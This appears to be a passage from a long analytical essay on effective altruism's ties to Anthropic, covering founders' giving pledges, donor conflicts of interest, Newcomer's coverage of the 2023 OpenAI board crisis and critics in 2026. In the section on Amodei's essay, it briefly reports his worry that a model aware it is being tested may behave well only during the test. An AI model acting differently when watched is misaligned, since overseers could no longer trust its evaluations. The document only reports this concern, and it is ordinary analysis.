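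The closest personal tie is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell. He once shared a home with Dario Amodei, is married to Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Fortune (2025) covered his hiring and noted that he had long been close to both siblings. At Anthropic he led work on a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. He therefore has a direct part in Anthropic's safety decisions, which Bankman-Fried, on Amodei's account, never had.

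The movement has also had a place in Anthropic's governance. In 2025, Zach Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can choose some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic has since appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who has no comparable link to the movement.

### "A bit of an outdated term"

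In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the label, which she thought was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything". Askell has signed the Giving What We Can pledge and was once married to MacAskill.

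Many effective altruists were annoyed, and some called the remarks dishonest. Critics pointed to the investors, the pledges and the marriage to Karnofsky, and one quoted the couple's 2017 wedding page, which said both were excited about effective altruism. Others thought quoting the page was unfair. A more serious complaint was that if Anthropic's leaders were evasive about something so easy to check, people would find it harder to trust them on matters outsiders cannot check. Some also thought it only fair that a company that had drawn money and staff from the movement should be willing to say so.

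An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist offered a partial defence. He thought the company was far closer to the movement in character than almost any other large firm, but far less so than an actual EA organisation, and that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also came from effective altruists. He still found the two quotations misleading on their own.

Askell's remark is easier to defend. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined, but still a small part of Anthropic's workforce. Daniela Amodei was entitled to say that she did not use the label for herself, but it is much harder to accept that she knew little about a movement in which her husband had founded two leading institutions. FTX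 had damaged the movement's reputation, which gave her an obvious reason to keep her distance, though she did not cite it.

### The pledges and the expected donations

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth from the company. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the combined pledge at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. By October the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), and at the offer price in November it was worth $112 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' donations of shares at up to three to one.

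None of this is guaranteed. Anthropic describes the founders' pledge in its listing documents as voluntary and revocable, a phrase Canelakes (2026) used in her headline, *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The pledge's value also rises and falls with the share price. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so in late 2026 the movement's financial recovery is still mostly a forecast.

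The money may not all go to EA causes. When Dario Amodei explained the pledge in January, he spoke of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). That worry about inequality could lead a donor to quite different charities from those GiveWell recommends. Employees who give through GiveWell or Coefficient Giving will probably fund malaria nets as well as AI safety research.

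The excitement is uncomfortably familiar to some effective altruists. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* describes a critical post that its author drafted about six months before FTX collapsed, when money was pouring into the movement and standards seemed to be slipping. The author regretted never publishing it and now felt the same unease again.

Courts could reclaim FTX's grants because the money was stolen. Anthropic's employees earned their shares lawfully in a company that took in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so charities that receive their donations are very unlikely to have to pay them back, even if the shares later crash.

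The conflict of interest, however, is more direct than it was with FTX. The AI safety groups that received Bankman-Fried's grants had no role in judging the crypto exchange the money came from, but Anthropic's employees may fund the organisations that check the company's safety claims. Karnofsky has acknowledged that these employees "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, already accuses Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund her group. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, nor from staff it works with directly on major risk decisions. Several other safety organisations have published no policy on donations from AI company employees.

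## How did Newcomer treat effective altruism and AI safety in later disputes over OpenAI and Anthropic?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four directors who voted him out had worked in the effective altruism movement, and by Monday commentators were blaming the movement for his dismissal. Eric Newcomer had by then published a defence of the board that did not mention effective altruism. Newcomer's lead articles on Anthropic in January and October 2026 did not mention it either.

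### The case for giving the board time

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and its directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors or employees. They removed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," and gave few details. Employees and investors immediately pressed for his return. Ron Conway, a veteran startup investor, called the removal the biggest coup since Apple pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985.

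In *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time*, Eric Newcomer urged the directors not to give in to that pressure. Altman had often cited the nonprofit when promoting OpenAI, including in testimony to Congress, so the company had earned public trust by having a board that could frustrate its investors. If OpenAI wanted credit for such a board, Eric Newcomer reasoned, it should expect the board to act when something seemed wrong. Sources told him that some directors felt unable to oversee the company because they couldn't believe what Altman told them.

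The post resembles his blind-spot argument of 2022. He had thought then that Bankman-Fried's professed values protected him from reporters, and now he thought the nonprofit had protected OpenAI's reputation and given Altman a "cloak". But effective altruism played a different role at OpenAI, where two people from the movement were trying to make a safeguard work, than it had at FTX, where it helped protect Bankman-Fried.

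Eric Newcomer also thought the directors had "bungled" their public explanation, and he doubted that they were withholding any single damning fact. He worried that Altman would start a new company, take the staff with him and end up with more power over AI than before. Instead, OpenAI agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman, and Toner and McCauley, the two directors from the effective altruism movement, lost their seats.

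His argument shows that the board deserved a hearing, but not that it was right. Altman declined to comment for the post, and its account of the directors' complaints came from unnamed sources. Asking for patience was also awkward, because the directors had removed a chief executive for lack of candour and then expected the public to trust them without saying what he had done.

### Three earlier breaks with Altman

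Eric Newcomer argued that these directors were not the first to question Altman's integrity, and he cited three earlier splits. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and others had left OpenAI to found Anthropic because OpenAI's approach troubled them. Altman had also left Y Combinator, the startup incubator he once ran, on bad terms, and had fallen out with Elon Musk over OpenAI.

The Y Combinator case is the most detailed because Eric Newcomer had reported on it himself. A source told him that the incubator had asked Altman to leave, and that Altman ended up with no role there, though the plan had been for him to become chairman or at least an adviser. While running it, Altman had been distracted by OpenAI, invested aggressively alongside the incubator and tried to expand into China. Eric Newcomer saw similar restlessness in 2023, when Altman was reportedly discussing a hardware company and raising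 billions for a chip venture.

Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator and chose Altman to run it, disputed the story in May 2024. He wrote that Y Combinator had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between the incubator and OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay. Graham was not a neutral witness, since he had long admired Altman. But even the less flattering account is mostly evidence of divided attention and ambition, whereas the OpenAI board's complaint was about honesty.

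The other two precedents are weaker. Amodei's group could have left because they disagreed with OpenAI's strategy, without thinking anyone had lied to them. Eric Newcomer asked what or who had worried them so much, but didn't have the answer. He gave the break with Musk a single sentence. The three cases suggest that some people who had worked closely with Altman came away unhappy, which was worth saying in a week when almost everyone in Silicon Valley was praising him.

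### What the outside review found

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately.

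That supports Eric Newcomer's reading of the dispute. However, the review also found that the board had acted in haste, "without a full inquiry" and without letting Altman answer its concerns, according to a passage quoted in the discussion *openai announces new members to board of directors*. The lawyers concluded that the directors had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require them to.

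The review has limits. OpenAI released only a summary of the report, and a committee of the new board commissioned the review after the company had already taken Altman back. One person interviewed for the review told the Washington Post that the lawyers had offered no confidential way to share information. Anyone still working under Altman would have had good reason to hold back.

### Did effective altruism bring Altman down?

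Jeff John Roberts, the Fortune editor who had discussed Bankman-Fried on Newcomer's podcast in July 2022, put effective altruism at the centre of the story. In *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, Roberts (2023) noted that a startup founded by a man named Sam had imploded for the second November in a row, and that both companies had links to the movement. He admitted it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed. His evidence was two directors' ties to it, those of Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and some colourful stories about a third director, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever had once burned a wooden effigy representing a dangerous AI, which does not show that he is an effective altruist.

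Investors were more certain. Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He stood to lose a great deal if the company fell apart.

Garrison Lovely's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, published in Obsolete, responded to a similar article from Semafor. Semafor had counted the fourth director, Quora head Adam D'Angelo, among those with deep ties to the movement because he had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana and voiced similar worries about AI. Lovely found that Toner's name appeared 87 times on the EA Forum and McCauley's 24 times, but D'Angelo's never did. None of the long-time effective altruists he asked thought D'Angelo was one of them. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had claimed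 that none of its directors were effective altruists. Lovely wrote that this was false and that Toner and McCauley had deep ties to the movement.

The board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, so a majority for removing Altman required all four of the others. The strongest objection to calling his removal a coup by effective altruists is that Toner and McCauley needed the votes of Sutskever and D'Angelo. But Toner's and McCauley's votes were also necessary, so the accuracy of that label depends on whether two directors with no connection to the movement would have voted the same way after hearing the same complaints.

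There is a good case that they would have. A director who can't trust the chief executive's reports can't do the job, whether the director is worried about human extinction or poor quarterly results. After leaving the board, Toner said the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. WilmerHale's findings fit that explanation.

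The argument for the other side starts with Eric Newcomer's own view that the possibility of existential risk "only amplifies the potential risk of any breakdown in trust". If so, how much dishonesty a director should tolerate depends on how dangerous the director believes AI to be. WilmerHale found that the decision was a matter of discretion, which means such beliefs could influence it. A director who thinks the company might cause a catastrophe could reasonably dismiss an executive whom another director would only warn.

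Effective altruism may also have contributed to Altman's dismissal in another way, because OpenAI's executives wanted to distance the company from it. Toner had mildly criticized OpenAI in an academic paper, and the executives discussed her on Slack. A commenter in *openai facts from a weekend*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, wrote that about two days before the dismissal, Sutskever saw them say in that discussion that OpenAI needed to shed its associations with the movement. The commenter suspected that this had turned Sutskever against Altman. The timing is suggestive, but the commenter was guessing at Sutskever's motives.

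One commenter in the movement argued in *sam altman open ai discussion thread* that its mistake had come much earlier, when effective altruists gave Altman money and credibility in exchange for a board seat before they had good reason to trust him. This resembles the complaint about MacAskill and Bankman-Fried. Lovely instead compared OpenAI's directors to the managers who tried to force Bankman-Fried out of Alameda in 2018. Those managers lacked the power to remove him, while the directors had the formal power to remove Altman and still lost.

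Eric Newcomer's claim that the board deserved a hearing holds whatever its members believed. But he also asked readers to keep an open mind about the directors, and he identified Toner only by her post at Georgetown University and McCauley only as a technology entrepreneur. He had written about effective altruism a year earlier and knew how much reputations had suffered from it. He should have mentioned the two directors' ties to effective altruism, because readers needed to know about them to judge the explanation he was asking the board to give.

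### Amodei's essay and the charge of regulatory capture

In January 2026 Dario Amodei published a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of advanced AI, and Newcomer received it warmly. Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *Anthropic's Throwdown on AI Safety Almost Got Lost*, admired his modesty. Amodei thought it likely, but not certain, that AI would do almost everything better than people within a few years. He sorted the risks into AI systems that turn against people, misuse by individuals, misuse by governments, social upheaval such as mass unemployment, and surprises nobody can yet foresee. He hoped the written principles Anthropic uses to train Claude would keep it well behaved, but he wasn't sure, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave well only during the test.

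Weber and Renbarger trusted Amodei's insight partly because Anthropic had a popular coding product and a valuation approaching $350 billion. This commercial success is good evidence that he understands what his models can do now, but much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

They also defended Amodei against David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who had accused him of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favour Anthropic over its competitors. They answered that Amodei had held the same views on AI risk since before Anthropic existed. That is a good reply to the charge that he invented his fears for commercial reasons, but sincere people can still propose rules that help their own companies.

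Anthropic runs a filter that blocks answers about biological weapons, and Amodei put its cost at about 5 per cent of the cost of running the models. He didn't expect every competitor to pay for something similar unless the law required it. Such a law might make the public safer, and it would also remove a cost advantage for Anthropic's less careful rivals. Amodei proposed milder rules, which would require the leading AI companies to disclose how they test their models and keep them safe. He said Anthropic already did this. The rules would be a fairly mild example of regulatory capture, because they would cost Anthropic almost nothing but wouldn't cost its large rivals much either, and small startups would be exempt.

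Weber and Renbarger replied to those who thought the dangers were exaggerated: "Maybe they're right. But what if they're wrong?" That possibility is enough to justify an easy precaution such as disclosure, but a drastic one, such as halting development, would need some estimate of how likely the danger is.

Their article on the essay, which is free to read, does not mention effective altruism. The omission matters less here than in 2023, because the merits of a disclosure rule do not depend on who proposes it. But Amodei's history with the movement bears on their best argument. His long consistency shows that he was sincere, but also that he formed his views among people who largely agreed with him. Newcomer had its own connection to Amodei, who had spoken at its 2024 summit. It had been readier to ask about Sacks's interests. One episode on its podcast page is titled "OF COURSE, Trump's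 AI Czar David Sacks Has ALSO Invested In AI".

By October Newcomer was mainly interested in whether Anthropic could pay its bills. Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever*, treated the coming stock market listing as a test of the whole AI boom. A draft prospectus showed an operating loss of around $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, and commitments to spend $518 billion on computing. Newcomer was also more suspicious of talk about safety, at least from OpenAI, and wrote that Altman had been "spinning" the delay of his company's listing as a response to safety concerns. But the same post noted that OpenAI had just scrapped the release of a model over such concerns, so the explanation was not obviously an excuse.

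### The critics of late 2026

By then, other writers were treating the movement itself as the danger, and they focused more on what effective altruists believe and who pays them. Newcomer had asked whether Altman was honest, whether Amodei's proposals made sense and whether Anthropic was a sound business.

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, objected both to the movement's closeness to AI companies and to its willingness to let AI inherit the future. Cutting the financial ties would remove the conflict of interest that donations from Anthropic's staff create, but it would not change anyone's values. Someone who counts the happiness of AI systems equally with that of people might accept a future in which AI replaces us. Dan Hendrycks made a similar argument, also in AI Frontiers, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction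 for a universe full of blissful AIs. The financial ties are easy enough to document, but supporting the charge about values requires evidence of what people at these companies want.

The money from Anthropic's listing alarmed several critics. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warned that billions of dollars would flow into a movement that Torres considers a cult. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis complained that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. The philosopher Peter Singer was more hopeful, and told Pollard that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Most of the employees' shares were still locked up, so the effects of the money were not yet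 known.

Two of the critics disagreed about the movement's basic method. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, singled out a 2010 blog post Amodei wrote while deciding whether to give $10,000 to a tuberculosis charity or a vaccination charity. Amodei had guessed that an adult's death was two or three times worse than an infant's. Shultz found it alienating to put numbers on lives like this. But a donor has to choose between two good charities somehow, and leaving out the numbers only makes the comparison harder to see.

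Scharpf (2026), a development economist by training, accepted such comparisons in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* but objected that Silicon Valley had taken the credit for them. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee were testing anti-poverty programmes with randomized trials years before effective altruism existed, and won a Nobel Prize for that work in 2019.

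Scharpf's charge of "moral laundering" is the closest of these criticisms to Eric Newcomer's 2022 essay, which called Bankman-Fried's virtue a cover for his misconduct. Both claims need evidence about motives. Scharpf pointed out that Anthropic had devoted more than 90 pages of its listing documents to warnings of catastrophic risks from its own technology. But companies going public have to disclose serious risks, so the warnings are weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. She also acknowledged that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demands to drop its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That refusal was expensive, which makes it less likely that the company was acting only for appearances.

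The Trump administration accused effective altruists of promoting AI "doom", Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. That criticism implies they are too hostile to the industry, whereas Williams thinks they are too friendly with it. Each description fits some effective altruists. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped to create it.

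Moskovitz, who helped fund Anthropic at the start and was once a non-voting observer on its board, is on both sides of that split. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that his shares were worth billions when the company went public, yet he had written several times on social media that AI was advancing too quickly for society to control. A financial stake in Anthropic does not always keep people quiet, but Moskovitz was already a billionaire. A small charity waiting for its first donation from an Anthropic employee has more to lose by speaking up.
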